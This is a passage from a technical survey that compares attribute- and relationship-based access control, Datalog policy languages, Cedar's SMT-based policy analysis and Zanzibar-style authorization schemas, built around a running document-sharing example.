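They then define two families of models. Basic ReBAC is a graph with several types of nodes and edges. Richer versions add attributes to nodes, to edges or to both. An edge attribute might record how far one organization trusts another. The richest version also allows structured attributes, so an edge can record which other edge it depends on. For example, a contractor's employee may hold a role at a client only while the client trusts the contractor, and ending the trust must also end the role. The ABAC family varies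 in whether it allows entity attributes, non-entity attributes and structured attributes. These are the main theorems:

| ABAC with | ReBAC with | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| non-entity attributes only | a basic graph | incomparable | an age or a clearance cannot point to another entity |
| entity attributes only | a basic graph | equivalent | each type of edge becomes an attribute, and each attribute a type of edge |
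| entity and non-entity attributes | node attributes | equivalent | non-entity attributes become node attributes |
| entity attributes only | edge attributes | ABAC is weaker | a plain list of entities has no place for a fact about each link |
| structured entity attributes | edge attributes | ABAC is stronger | structured attributes can nest, but these edge attributes cannot |
| structured attributes of both kinds | structured node and edge attributes | equivalent | each side can store the other's tuples |
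| finite domains only | a graph that gains nodes | ABAC cannot follow | a new node would be a value outside the fixed range |

The last row matters for P3. If the attribute "folder" can only have the values Clients, Bids and Drafts, nobody can file a document in a folder that a colleague creates tomorrow. A system that never has more than 1,000 folders at once might manage by reusing 1,000 names, but the assumption about names rules this out. Finite domains are enough if the nodes stay the same and only the edges change.

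### Looking up the chain or storing it

Ahmed and colleagues describe two ways to encode a chain of relationships in attributes. Suppose Ben shares his calendar with his friends and their friends, and Dev is again a friend of both Ben and Ana:

```
Ben -- Cara      Cara -- Ana
Ben -- Dev       Dev  -- Ana
```

With attribute chaining, the system stores only direct friends and follows the chain when a request arrives:

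```
may_view(u, o)  iff  u ∈ friend(owner(o))  or  u ∈ friend(friend(owner(o)))
```

When Ana asks, owner(calendar) returns Ben, and friend(Ben) returns Cara and Dev. Applying "friend" to a set combines the friends of all its members, so applying it to Cara and Dev returns Ben and Ana. Because Ana is in the result, the system allows her request.

With composite attributes, the system works out the chains in advance. Each user gets a friendOfFriend attribute, and the calendar gets friendOfOwner and friendOfFriendOfOwner. To check access, the system then only has to look for Ana in a stored value.

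Now suppose Cara and Ana stop being friends. In this table, "Cara.Ana" means "Ana, reached through Cara". The lists leave out routes that return to their starting point.

| Stored value | Before | After | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| friend(Cara) | Ben, Ana | Ben | both encodings |
| friend(Ana) | Cara, Dev | Dev | both encodings |
| friendOfFriend(Ben) | Cara.Ana, Dev.Ana | Dev.Ana | composite attributes |
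| friendOfFriend(Ana) | Cara.Ben, Dev.Ben | Dev.Ben | composite attributes |
| friendOfFriend(Cara) | Ben.Dev, Ana.Dev | Ben.Dev | composite attributes |
| friendOfFriend(Dev) | Ben.Cara, Ana.Cara | Ben.Cara | composite attributes |
| friendOfFriendOfOwner(calendar) | Cara.Ana, Dev.Ana | Dev.Ana | composite attributes |

Chaining requires two changes and composite attributes require seven, including changes for Ben and Dev, who had no part in the quarrel.

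The table also shows why the system needs information about paths. If friendOfFriend(Ben) contained only the name Ana, the system could not tell from it whether to remove her. She should stay here because Dev still connects her to Ben, but without Dev she should be removed. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the system has to store the path. In this example, it could also store a count of the paths or recompute the list from everyone's direct friends, though recomputing it means following the chain again.

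By their estimate, chaining takes polynomial time for a decision and constant time for an update, and the reverse is true of composite attributes. If everyone had 100 friends, ending one friendship could change up to 200 friendOfFriend lists, plus the stored values of resources those people own. Until the system corrects the relevant list, someone who should have lost access keeps it.

Ahmed and colleagues therefore recommend composite attributes for graphs that don't change, and chaining for dense graphs that change often. A system can also combine the two. For example, a system that stores friendOfFriend can follow four steps of friendship with two lookups. They conjecture that some mixture of the two is best in most situations, but they did not measure any implementation.

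Practitioners use both methods. OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Related and Nested Entities Profile Version 1.0* (2024), an addition to the XACML standard, supports chaining by letting attribute policies refer to the attributes of related entities. Bui, Stoller and Li (2017), in *Greedy and Evolutionary Algorithms for Mining Relationship-Based Access Control Policies*, observe that administrators typically work around the limits of plain ABAC by duplicating information. For example, they give each user a "college" attribute so that policies need not look up the college through another object.

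### What the equivalence leaves out

The theorems are mainly about what each kind of model can store. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left policy languages out of their classification. They also did not formally specify the models, because using Tripunitara and Li's framework would have limited the results to particular versions. The proofs are sketches, and in the dissertation *Expressive Power, Safety and Cloud Implementation of Attribute and Relationship Based Access Control Models* (2017), Ahmed calls the comparison "conceptual and semi-formal". Elsewhere in the dissertation, Ahmed compares ABACα with another attribute model by mapping every state, operation and query. The comparison with ReBAC has no such mapping, so it doesn't establish a state-matching reduction.

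Ending Cara and Ana's friendship takes one step in the graph, where it is a single edge, but the attribute version has to change two lists. If the system changes them one at a time, then for a moment Ana's list includes Cara but Cara's no longer includes Ana, and no state of the graph corresponds to that. Transferring ownership under ARBAC97 had the same problem. Here, a designer can avoid it with an operation that changes both lists at once, or by storing each friendship on only one side.

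The sketched argument that entity attributes and basic graphs are equivalent also has a gap. Ahmed and colleagues encode relationships as attributes by using chains of lookups or composite attributes. But when they encode attributes as relationships, they allow only one-level relationships in the policy, so the encoding doesn't cover attribute policies that use chaining. Ahmed's dissertation omits this restriction but doesn't add an argument for the longer chains.

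For simple chains the gap is easy to close, since friend(friend(x)) is just a path with two edges. It is harder to close for rules that compare sets. An attribute rule could require that every team that owns a folder is one of Ana's teams:

```
owners(folder) ⊆ teams(Ana)
```

RPPM's path conditions can't express this, because they test whether a path exists, not whether every owner has a certain property. Hybrid logic can express it if the graph includes teams and folders. So whether relationships can replace attributes depends on which relationship language the designer has.

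P3 is a problem in the other direction. For document 17, an attribute policy can look up the folder three times and then check its owner:

```
owner(folder(folder(folder(document 17)))) ∈ teams(Ana)
```

If a colleague moves the document into a new subfolder of Drafts, the rule needs a fourth lookup. Without recursion, attribute rules, like hybrid logic, can cover any fixed depth but not every depth. Composite attributes like those Ahmed and colleagues describe also have a fixed depth. RPPM's contains⁺ covers every depth, so the claim that relationships add something is correct here for the usual attribute languages.

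A system can get around the limit by storing the closure, which here means all the folders above each document:

```
ancestors(document 17) = {Drafts, Bids, Clients}
P3 holds  iff  owner(a) ∈ teams(Ana) for some a ∈ ancestors(document 17)
```

This rule works at any depth. In a folder tree, the system doesn't need to store paths, because each folder has only one parent. But if someone moves Drafts and the 10,000 documents below it to another team's folder, the system has to update "ancestors" for every document. Ana's agent might be able to send one of those documents before the update reaches it.

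ABAC can express P3 in a static comparison, because for any given graph the stored values produce the right answers. In a dynamic comparison, it can express P3 only if the program that keeps "ancestors" up to date counts as part of the model, because that program performs the recursion that the policy language can't.

### Attribute values as nodes

To turn attributes into relationships, a designer can add one node for each possible value. Crampton and Sellwood show that RBAC is an instance of their model. Security levels fit too, if edges record their order:

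```
Ana           --clearance-->    confidential
confidential  --above-->        internal
internal      --above-->        public
document 17   --sensitivity-->  internal
```

The first half of P2 is now a path condition. The path goes from Ana to her clearance, down one or more "above" edges, then backwards along a "sensitivity" edge to document 17. A second rule without the "above" edges covers documents whose level equals Ana's clearance.

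This encoding casts doubt on the first row of the table of theorems, which lists ReBAC and ABAC with non-entity attributes as incomparable. Under the table's assumptions, every non-entity attribute has a finite domain, so a basic graph could represent each value as a node. ReBAC would then be strictly more expressive. The sketch supports only the claim that non-entity attributes can't encode relationships, but incomparability also requires that relationships can't encode non-entity attributes.

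Similarly, the separations in the rows about edge attributes hold only if the designer is not allowed to add new kinds of entities. Otherwise, the designer could represent Ben's assignment to Bids as a node with edges to Ben, to Bids and to Cara, who made the assignment, and would need no edge attribute or structured attribute.

Such encodings can be awkward. Bruns and colleagues note that a policy could define a teacher as someone who teaches somebody, but they see no natural relationship that could replace "is diabetic". Their language therefore keeps properties like this as labels on nodes.

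Numbers and time are a more serious difficulty. Fuchs gives the example of a rule that children under 13 may not watch PG-13 films without a parent's permission. A graph can contain a node for each rating and a group for people who are old enough, but it can't compute when a child turns 13, so a program outside the policy has to add the child to the group on the right day. In another example, a company officer may transfer money only between 09:00 and 17:00, at most five times a day. Outside code would have to add edges every morning and remove them in the evening or after the fifth transfer. Fuchs objects that a bug in this code can defeat the policy, even though the access control system has no control over the code.

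In principle, a designer could also make a node for every minute, but a year would need 525,600 nodes, and the edge marking the current time would have to move every minute. For numbers without an upper limit, no finite set of nodes is enough. For instance, enforcing a rule that a transfer may not exceed the officer's credit line may require comparing amounts that nobody has used before. Ahmed and colleagues' theorems don't cover this case, because they assume finite domains for all non-entity attributes.

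The usual remedy is to put a condition on an edge, such as "valid until 17:00", and test it when a request arrives, as some Zanzibar-style systems do. The outside program then no longer has to remove the edge at 17:00. But this makes the model a hybrid, in which the graph supplies the path and an attribute test determines whether each edge on it is still valid.

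## What does logic programming contribute to policy languages, and why do some avoid recursion?

Datalog, a logic language, can express policies that follow folders to an unlimited depth, which attribute rules cannot do, and policies that check whether two people are equally far below the same manager, which path conditions cannot do. A Datalog program consists of facts, such as "Sales owns Clients", and if-then rules for deriving more facts. DeTreville (2002) applies this to access control in *Binder, a Logic-Based Security Language*, where a system grants a request if it can derive the matching permission and refuses it otherwise.

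### Deriving facts in rounds

Here are five facts from the running example and three rules. Capital letters are variables, and ":-" means "if".

```
member(ana, sales).
owns(sales, clients).
contains(clients, bids).
contains(bids, drafts).
contains(drafts, doc17).

inside(X, F)   :- contains(F, X).
inside(X, F)   :- contains(G, X), inside(G, F).
team_doc(U, X) :- member(U, T), owns(T, F), inside(X, F).
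```

The second rule is recursive, because "inside" appears on both sides. An evaluator applies all the rules to the facts it has, adds the results, and repeats until a round adds nothing new:

| Round | New facts |
|---|---|
| 1 | inside(bids, clients), inside(drafts, bids), inside(doc17, drafts) |
| 2 | inside(drafts, clients), inside(doc17, bids), team_doc(ana, bids) |
| 3 | inside(doc17, clients), team_doc(ana, drafts) |
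| 4 | team_doc(ana, doc17) |
| 5 | none |

The result is the least fixpoint, the smallest set that contains the five facts and to which the rules add nothing. A larger set that includes team_doc(ben, doc17) could also satisfy the rules, but that fact doesn't follow from the five facts and the rules.

The process always stops, because Datalog has no function symbols and so cannot create new names. The six names here allow at most 36 "inside" facts. Even if someone put Clients inside Drafts by mistake, the evaluator would stop once it ran out of new facts.

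### Three models in one language

The first three policies for Ana's agent become:

```
p1(U)             :- role(U, analyst).
p2(U, X, R)       :- clearance(U, C), sensitivity(X, S), S ≤ C,
                     domain(R, D), approved(D).
p3(U, X)          :- team_doc(U, X).
may_send(U, X, R) :- p1(U), p2(U, X, R), p3(U, X).
```

The three models can be written as fragments of one language. P1 is a simple lookup, though a role hierarchy of unlimited depth would need recursion. P2 combines several attributes and compares two of them, but plain Datalog has no ≤ operator. With three security levels, an administrator can list the ordered pairs as facts. For times and amounts of money, designers add constraints, which are built-in tests on values. Only P3 needs recursion.

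Two rules are enough for the policy about a common manager:

```
level(X, Y) :- reports_to(X, M), reports_to(Y, M).
level(X, Y) :- reports_to(X, M), reports_to(Y, N), level(M, N).
```

The condition "at least two common friends" takes one Datalog rule that mentions both friends and requires them to be different. Datalog with this inequality test therefore covers both the patterns that only hybrid logic could express and those that only path conditions could. *A Datalog Framework for Modeling Relationship-based Access Control Policies* (Pasarella and Lobo, 2017) uses a class of Datalog programs to merge the two approaches, and extends it to negative authorizations and policies that involve time.

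### Why negation needs layers

Suppose nobody may send documents that are in a sealed folder:

```
blocked(X)        :- sealed(F), inside(X, F).
may_send(U, X, R) :- p1(U), p2(U, X, R), p3(U, X), not blocked(X).
```

An evaluator that applied the second rule too early might allow a call before it had derived that the document was blocked, so it has to finish deriving "inside" and "blocked" first. A program is stratified if its author can sort the predicates into layers so that each rule negates only predicates from lower layers. Rules can still use predicates from their own layer without negation, so recursion remains possible.

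Some programs have no such layers. Imagine that two teams each write one of these rules:

```
editor(ana) :- not editor(ben).
editor(ben) :- not editor(ana).
```

The rules have two minimal solutions, one in which only Ana is an editor and one in which only Ben is, and they give no reason to prefer either. *Decentralized Composite Access Control* (Tsankov, Marinovic and colleagues, 2014) points out that even the single rule "a if not b" has two minimal models. Layers settle that case because no rule derives b, so b is false and a is true.

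### Cheap to evaluate, impossible to compare

Evaluating a fixed Datalog policy takes time polynomial in the number of facts. With n names, a rule with v variables has at most nᵛ instances. The second "level" rule has four variables, so 1,000 employees give up to 10¹² instances, although an engine that looks up each employee's one manager considers only a million pairs. The exponent depends on the policy, and if the policy can grow too, the worst case is exponential. Becker, Fournet and Gordon, in *Design and Semantics of a Decentralized Authorization Language*, consider the polynomial measure the relevant one because facts usually outnumber rules by several orders of magnitude.

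Comparing two policies is much harder. They are equivalent if they give the same answers for every possible set of facts. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1993 theorem by Shmueli that no algorithm can decide this for all Datalog programs, because recursive rules can encode context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as matching brackets. The "level" rules, for instance, accept any number of steps up followed by the same number down. Two policies of this kind are equivalent exactly when their grammars generate the same sequences, and no algorithm can decide that for all context-free grammars.

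Not all recursion causes this problem. An algorithm can compare two path conditions such as contains⁺ by comparing two finite automata. Removing recursion is also not always enough, because rules that can use negation and search through all entities can express first-order logic, for which equivalence is also undecidable.

### Policies with several authors

A single Datalog program is impractical when independent organizations supply the facts and rules. In DeTreville's language, Binder, each party signs its statements with its own cryptographic key, and the recipient stores them as things that this party "says". The firm could then accept its partner's list of employees with one rule:

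```
employee(X, partner) :- partner_hr says employee(X, partner).
```

Without such a rule, an imported statement has no effect. Parties can sign rules as well as facts. For example, the partner's personnel office can sign a rule that accepts a subsidiary's list, and the firm can then follow the whole chain itself.

Binder has no negation, so nobody can gain access by withholding a statement. But for the same reason, a new statement cannot take access away, so Binder cannot express the revocation of a certificate. DeTreville discusses three extensions that would allow this: expiry dates, rules that require fresh statements, and a shared record of which statements are still valid.

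Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, in *Design of a Role-based Trust-management Framework*, present the RT family, to which RT[ ] and RT[∩] belong. Its basic statements each translate into one Datalog rule without negation. The most distinctive kind delegates to strangers on the basis of their attributes. In one example, a publisher gives a discount to students of any accredited university:

```
student(Z) :- university(X), X says student_id(Z).
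```

The publisher doesn't need to know the universities, because an accrediting board says which ones qualify. RT can also require two different people to approve an action. It does this without negation, because checking that someone does not hold a role requires complete information about the role, which is hard to get in a distributed system.

Becker reports in *Cassandra* that real policies use standard patterns, such as role hierarchies, in many subtly different forms. The Cassandra language therefore has "tunable expressiveness", meaning that designers can choose which kinds of constraint it supports. Cassandra limits this choice because some constraints make queries intractable.

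SecPAL, the language of Becker, Fournet and Gordon, instead accepts any constraint that a program can check in polynomial time once all its variables have values, and it requires the rule's other conditions to supply those values. In P2, for example, the system would look up Ana's clearance and the document's sensitivity before comparing them.

SecPAL also controls how far delegation can go. The file server might let Ana decide who can read document 17:

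```
FileServer says Ana can say₀ X can read document 17 
```

The subscript 0 means that Ana can choose readers but cannot let anyone else choose them, as she could with the subscript ∞. In two earlier languages, XrML and Delegation Logic, a delegate such as Ana could get around this limit by stating that anyone who "can read2" the document can read it, and then letting her agent decide who "can read2" it. SecPAL prevents this, because under the subscript 0 Ana's conclusion can depend only on her own statements.

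SecPAL allows negation only in the final query, not in the rules, so the rules don't need to be divided into layers. A bank can still require that the manager who authorizes a payment is not the one who initiated it. Query time remains polynomial in the number of facts.

### Missing and conflicting decisions

These languages grant access if any applicable rule does. Tsankov and colleagues' BelLog can combine policies in other ways too, because it has four truth values: true, false, missing and conflicting. It can express every operator on these values, including PBel's. It also adds recursion, which lets a decision about a folder extend to all its subfolders.

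One of their examples shows how easily such policies go wrong. In a research system, several project leaders set policies for the same files. If these policies conflict, only project leaders should get access. If there is no decision, anyone may have access to public files. The administrator writes two steps:

1. If the leaders' policies conflict, use the answer to "is the requester a project leader?"
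2. If the result is missing, use the answer to "is the file public?"

In a test where the system knows that Fred is not a leader, it correctly refuses him access. But if the system has no information about whether he is a leader, step 1 returns "missing", and step 2 then gives him access to a public file despite the conflict.

To rule out such errors, an analyst has to check every possible set of facts. This check is co-NP-complete when the set of names is finite and fixed, and the numbers of arguments and variables are also fixed. It is undecidable in general over all sets of names, but becomes decidable if every input fact concerns only one entity, as in "Document 17 is confidential". That condition excludes facts that relate two entities, such as "Clients contains Bids", so the decidable fragment leaves out relationship graphs.

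### Cedar's opposite choice

Cedar, which Amazon Web Services developed, gives up recursion and general loops to make such analysis possible. If security levels are numbers, all three policies fit in one rule:

```
permit (
  principal in Role::"analyst",
  action == Action::"send_file",
  resource)
when {
  resource.sensitivity <= principal.clearance &&
  ["partner", "auditor"].contains(context.domain) &&
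  resource in principal.teamFolders
};
```

Here teamFolders is the set of folders that Ana's teams own. The operator "in" tests whether document 17 is below any of these folders, at any depth in the entity hierarchy. This takes no recursion because the application gives Cedar all the ancestors of each entity in advance. Torlak (2024), in slides also titled *Cedar*, explains that checking whether one entity is below another therefore takes constant time. These ancestor sets are the stored closure from the attribute encoding of P3. Cedar makes the closure part of its data model, and the application has to keep it up to date.

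Cedar cannot search for a team that Ana belongs to and that also owns one of the document's folders. The application has to connect members to their teams' folders, for instance by copying each team's folders into its members' teamFolders. Cutler and colleagues avoid the copying in a similar example by adding "views" to the hierarchy. The Clients folder would belong to the sales team's view, which would belong to each member's view. When the team gets a new folder, the application adds one link instead of updating every member.

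Other relationship policies vary in how well they fit:

- **Friend of a friend.** If friendship is mutual, Cedar can test whether the owner's and the requester's sets of friends overlap. Allowing one more step requires extra stored data, because Cedar can't loop over the friends.
- **Two common friends.** Cedar can test whether two sets overlap, but it can't count the shared members.
- **Any chain of friendships.** The hierarchy must not contain cycles, and mutual friendship creates them. The application would have to work out who is connected to whom and store the result.
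- **Several owners.** The rule "principal in resource.owner.readers" works for one owner. In their version of GitHub's permissions, Cutler and colleagues allow each repository only one owner, an organization, while the original model allows several.

Cutler and colleagues accordingly write that Cedar supports roles and attributes natively but "can encode" relationships.

### How the solver compares policies

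In return, Cedar can compare policies automatically. A symbolic compiler turns a question, such as whether two policies are equivalent, into a formula for an SMT solver, which works like a SAT solver but also handles numbers, strings and sets. If the policies differ, the solver finds a request and a set of entities for which only one policy allows the request. The analysis is sound, so it never misses a difference, and complete, so it never reports a difference that doesn't exist. Cutler and colleagues proved this on paper and were working on a machine-checked proof when they published. They know of no earlier authorization language with such an encoding.

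The main difficulty was Cedar's entity hierarchy, which cannot contain cycles. Without this rule, a solver will treat "team A is in team B and team B is in team A" as possible and report a false counterexample. Stating the rule for all teams requires a "for all" quantifier, which makes the problem undecidable. But a Cedar policy has no loops, so it can refer to only a limited number of entities. The compiler states the rule only for those entities, which keeps the problem decidable. With recursion or a search through all entities, there would be no such limit.

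In one test, Cutler and colleagues split each policy that covers a list of actions into separate policies for the individual actions. This changes the meaning if a listed action has subordinate actions, because the original policy also covers those. The analysis confirmed the correct versions and caught the faulty ones. The median analysis time for each application was between 45 and 134 milliseconds, fast enough to run whenever someone edits a policy.

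The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of Cedar, not to the separate program that makes real decisions. Torlak reports that failed proof attempts revealed 6 bugs and that random tests comparing the model with the program revealed 26. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) argues that such tests don't prove the program matches the model. It proposes generating machine-checked C code from policies instead, but only for a narrower language than Cedar.

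### A speed test

Cutler and colleagues also compared Cedar's speed with that of OpenFGA, a relationship-based system modelled on Google's Zanzibar, and Rego, a policy language based on Datalog. They wrote policies for three applications: one like Google Drive, one like GitHub and a to-do list. For each data size they generated 200 random data sets with 500 requests each, and they checked that all three systems gave the same answers. These are the times in microseconds for the Google Drive example, where the size is the number of users, groups, documents and folders of each kind:

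| System | Median, size 5 | Median, size 50 | 99th percentile, size 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4 | 5 | under 10 |
| OpenFGA | 89 | 219 | 3,012 |
| Rego | 76 | 676 | 1,933 |

Across the three applications, Cedar was about 29 to 35 times as fast as OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego.

These ratios probably overstate the advantage of Cedar's design. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon, the data sets were small, and OpenFGA's developers had said that the in-memory storage used in the test was mainly for debugging. More importantly, the timings exclude loading the data, and Cedar's data already includes every entity's ancestors, while Rego had to search the graph during each request. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that Rego scales much better if the application computes the ancestors beforehand. The test therefore shows that Cedar decides quickly once the ancestors are available,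 but it doesn't measure the work of updating them when someone moves a large folder.

### Policies written by language models

Recent work uses Cedar's analysis to check policies that language models write. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) turns an agent's instructions and tool definitions into Cedar policies. An automatic check looks for syntax errors, violations of the schema (the declared types of entities and actions) and contradictions that make the policies impossible to satisfy. A policy can pass this check and still allow the wrong calls.

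*AutoCedar* (2026) goes further by comparing the generated policy with requirements written as Cedar policies. For the firm, one requirement could allow sending files only to approved domains. The solver checks whether the requirement allows everything that the generated policy allows. If not, it returns a specific request that only the generated policy allows, such as sending document 17 to an unapproved domain, and the model can use this example to correct the policy. The system finalizes the requirements, based on reviewed material, before the model starts writing. If the reviewers forgot to include P3, the solver would not detect that the policy lets Ana's agent send other teams' documents.

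## What can Zanzibar-style schemas express?

Cedar relies on the application to supply every document's ancestors. Zanzibar, the authorization service behind Google Drive, Calendar and YouTube, instead stores individual links and follows them when a request arrives. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues published Google's design in *Zanzibar* in 2019, when the service held more than 2 trillion links for hundreds of Google applications. Two open-source systems, OpenFGA and SpiceDB, now build on the design. Zanzibar's language is expressive enough to cover all this software, but a few equations can show its limits.

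### Tuples and rewrites

A relation tuple has the form object#relation@user and records that the user holds the relation to the object. In place of a single user, it can name a userset, such as team:sales#member, which stands for everyone who is a member of the sales team. A tuple can also link two objects. These five hold the data for P3:

```
team:sales     # member @ ana
folder:clients # owner  @ team:sales#member
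folder:bids    # parent @ folder:clients
folder:drafts  # parent @ folder:bids
document:17    # parent @ folder:drafts
```

The second tuple makes every member of the sales team an owner of Clients, including people who join later. The "parent" tuples give nobody access by themselves. Their effect depends on the schema, which contains userset rewrites, rules that define who holds one relation to an object in terms of other relations. In OpenFGA's notation, a schema for P3 is:

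```
type user
type team
  relations
    define member: [user, team#member]
type folder
  relations
    define parent: [folder]
    define owner: [team#member]
    define team_user: owner or team_user from parent
type document
  relations
    define parent: [folder]
    define team_user: team_user from parent
```

A rewrite has three basic operations:

- **Direct tuples** (Zanzibar's name is "_this"). The square brackets list what a tuple for this relation may name. Because "member" allows team#member, teams can contain other teams.
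- **Another relation on the same object** ("computed_userset"). Every owner of a folder is also a team_user of it.
- **A relation on a linked object** ("tuple_to_userset"). The expression "team_user from parent" follows the parent link and takes the team_users of the folder it finds.

Schema authors combine these with "or" (union), "and" (intersection) and "but not" (exclusion).

### The meaning as equations

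Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, give the language a formal meaning as part of a framework for delegating permissions to AI agents. Each relation k and object o has a set of users ⟦k⟧(o), and a check asks whether a user is in that set. They define the sets by recursion on the rewrite. Case by case, for a relation k with rewrite e:

```
⟦k⟧(o)              = ⟦e⟧(o)
⟦this⟧(o)           = every u with a tuple o#k@u,
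                      plus all of ⟦m⟧(p) for every tuple o#k@p#m
⟦computed(m)⟧(o)    = ⟦m⟧(o)
⟦m from r⟧(o)       = all of ⟦m⟧(p) for every tuple o#r@p
⟦e1 or e2⟧(o)       = ⟦e1⟧(o) ∪ ⟦e2⟧(o)
⟦e1 and e2⟧(o)      = ⟦e1⟧(o) ∩ ⟦e2⟧(o)
⟦e1 but not e2⟧(o)  = ⟦e1⟧(o) \ ⟦e2⟧(o)
```

The last symbol removes the second set from the first. The clause about tuples that name a userset comes from the recursive check in Pang and colleagues' paper, because Ibrahim and Li's simplified tuples name only principals and objects.

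Formal accounts like this are rare. V-Sekai's *Relationship-Based Access Control for Zone Permissions* (2026) refers to a specification in Lean, a proof checker, but the specification covers only one game project's permission model. Nobody appears to have published a machine-checked semantics for the full rewrite language, comparable to the model behind Cedar.

The P3 schema also translates directly into Datalog. Here the predicates that begin with "t_" hold the stored tuples:

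```
member(U, T)    :- t_member(T, U).
member(U, T)    :- t_member_set(T, S), member(U, S).
owner(U, F)     :- t_owner_set(F, T), member(U, T).
team_user(U, F) :- owner(U, F).
team_user(U, X) :- t_parent(X, F), team_user(U, F).
```

The last rule applies to both folders and documents. All five rules follow at most one stored link from the object and pass the user U along unchanged.

### One check, step by step

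When Ana's agent asks to send document 17, the enforcement point can check whether Ana is a team_user of it:

| Step | Is Ana in this set? | What the system finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | team_user of document 17 | parent link to Drafts |
| 2 | team_user of Drafts | no owner; parent link to Bids |
| 3 | team_user of Bids | no owner; parent link to Clients |
| 4 | team_user of Clients | owner tuple for team:sales#member |
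| 5 | member of sales | tuple for Ana, so the answer is yes |

If a colleague moves Drafts to another team's folder, only its parent link changes, however many documents it contains. But checks take longer because they have to follow these links. Pang and colleagues found this "pointer chasing" slow for deeply nested groups, so Zanzibar keeps a flattened index, Leopard, for selected data. Leopard stores each user's direct groups and each group's direct and indirect subgroups, so a membership check only tests whether the two lists overlap. One changed tuple can then require tens of thousands of changes to the index. Storing ancestors in an attribute system involves the same trade-off, except that Zanzibar's own software does the updating.

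Outdated tuples can also give people access they shouldn't have. Suppose an administrator removes Ben from a folder and a colleague then adds new documents to it. A server with an old copy of the tuples might let Ben read the new documents. Zanzibar therefore lets the application store a timestamped token with each version of a document, and later checks must use tuples at least as recent as the timestamp.

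### Union gives regular paths

A schema that uses only "or" accepts a regular set of label paths, meaning one that a finite automaton can recognize. The following is derived from the equations and is not a theorem from the literature.

The automaton has one state for each relation of each type, plus an accepting state for reaching the user. A direct tuple that names a user leads to the accepting state. One that names a userset, such as team:sales#member, leads to the state for "member", and its label records both relation names. A computed relation changes the state without reading an edge, and "m from r" reads an edge r and moves to the state for m. "Or" allows a choice of moves. The automaton is finite because a schema has finitely many relations. A user is in the smallest solution of the equations exactly when some path from the object to the user takes the automaton to its accepting state.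 For P3, the path consists of one or more parent edges, an owner edge and one or more member edges.

In the other direction, a designer can turn any such automaton into a schema by defining a relation for each state. *Relationship-Based Access Control for OpenMRS* (2015) describes older research models whose policy languages also resemble regular expressions. Compared with Crampton and Sellwood's path conditions, Zanzibar gains one thing and loses another. It can repeat a choice, so this rule covers any mixture of the three kinds of folder link that defeated path conditions without "or":

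```
define team_user: owner or team_user from contained_in
                  or team_user from linked_in or team_user from mounted_in
```

A Zanzibar-style schema can follow a link only from the object that the tuple is about. If a policy needs the reverse direction, the application must store a second tuple. This is easy to overlook when reading a policy. In one OpenFGA example, Bob owns a document in the root folder, but that doesn't give him the right to view the folder. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B, a language model tested as a guardrail, made only one wrong approval, which was to let Bob view the folder.

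The derivation depends on a restriction in OpenFGA's *Configuration Language*: the relation after "from" must consist of stored tuples that name single objects. Without it, one "from" could conceal a whole derived path. Feldera's *Implementing a dynamic FGA model*, a guide to building a similar engine on a database, has no such restriction, and its rules can join two derived relations. That is enough for the policy about employees equally far below a common manager:

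```
reports_to(X, M) and manages(M, Y)  →  level(X, Y)
reports_to(X, M) and level(M, N)    →  half(X, N)
half(X, N)       and manages(N, Y)  →  level(X, Y)
```

These rules extend a chain at both ends, so the number of steps up and down stays equal. Zanzibar's rewrites can extend a chain only at the object's end.

### What intersection adds

Intersection can require several paths at once, all ending at the same user. OpenFGA's documentation has this rule for folders:

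```
define viewer: ([user] or viewer from parent) and member from organization
```

If Ana has been made a viewer of Clients, she can view Drafts only if she belongs to the organization of each folder: Drafts, Bids and Clients. The number of memberships she needs grows with how deeply the folders are nested. A fixed list of k separate path conditions can't replace this rule, because each path from the folder to Ana passes through at most one organization. With more than k folders, each in a different organization, at least one membership would go unchecked.

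Intersection also answers an objection that Fuchs bases on the rule about films and parental permission: relationships struggle to require that the person who grants permission is a parent of that particular child. The objection assumes that the language only takes unions. With intersection, the application can store each permission as an object with links to the child and the grantor:

```
type permission:  define valid_child: child and children from grantor
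type film:        define viewer: valid_child from permission
```

The two paths separate at the permission and meet again at the child. Paths that separate can meet again only at the user, so Zanzibar cannot require the same team to own the folder and look after the partner firm. Suppose we replace that team with two teams with the same members, one that owns the folder and one that looks after the firm. The policy should now deny Ana access, but every equation gives the same result for her as before. For the same reason, Zanzibar cannot count common friends, since adding a second friend with the same links as the first doesn't change any result.

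| Pattern | Can Zanzibar's rewrites express it? |
|---|---|
| Friend of a friend | yes |
| P3, at any folder depth | yes |
| Folder links of several kinds, in any mixture | yes |
| The grantor of a permission is the child's parent | yes, with intersection |
| P3, and the same team looks after the partner firm | no |
| At least two common friends | no |
| Equally far below the same manager | no |

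Each "no" assumes that the application doesn't work out the answer itself and store it as a tuple.

### Exclusion inside a cycle

If a schema uses only "or" and "and", its equations always have a smallest solution, even when the data contains cycles, because adding a user to one set can never remove anyone from another. The same is true of Datalog without negation. A smallest solution is no longer guaranteed if the schema also uses exclusion.

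AuthZed's *Cyclical Relationships and Traversal Limits*, part of the documentation for SpiceDB, gives an example in which a group's members are its direct members minus those it bans:

```
secondgroup # direct_member @ tom
firstgroup  # direct_member @ secondgroup#member
bannedgroup # direct_member @ firstgroup#member
firstgroup  # banned        @ bannedgroup#member
```

Tom is a member of firstgroup exactly if he is not in bannedgroup. But he is in bannedgroup exactly if he is a member of firstgroup, so the equations have no solution. With different data, the equations can also have two solutions. If Tom is a direct member of two groups that ban each other's members, he could consistently belong to either one but not both. In the terminology of *Rule Rewriting Revisited* (2026), a paper on Datalog, the first set of tuples has no stable model and the second has two. Sorting the predicates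 into layers can't help, because "member" and "banned" depend on each other.

SpiceDB accepts such schemas but requires the data to be free of cycles. It does not detect cycles, so a check that enters one continues until it either finds the user and returns "allowed" or reaches a depth limit, 50 steps by default, and returns an error. A very deep folder tree can cause the same error. AuthZed recommends that before nesting group B inside group A, the application should confirm that A is not already inside B. Two administrators who write opposite links at the same moment could still both pass that test.

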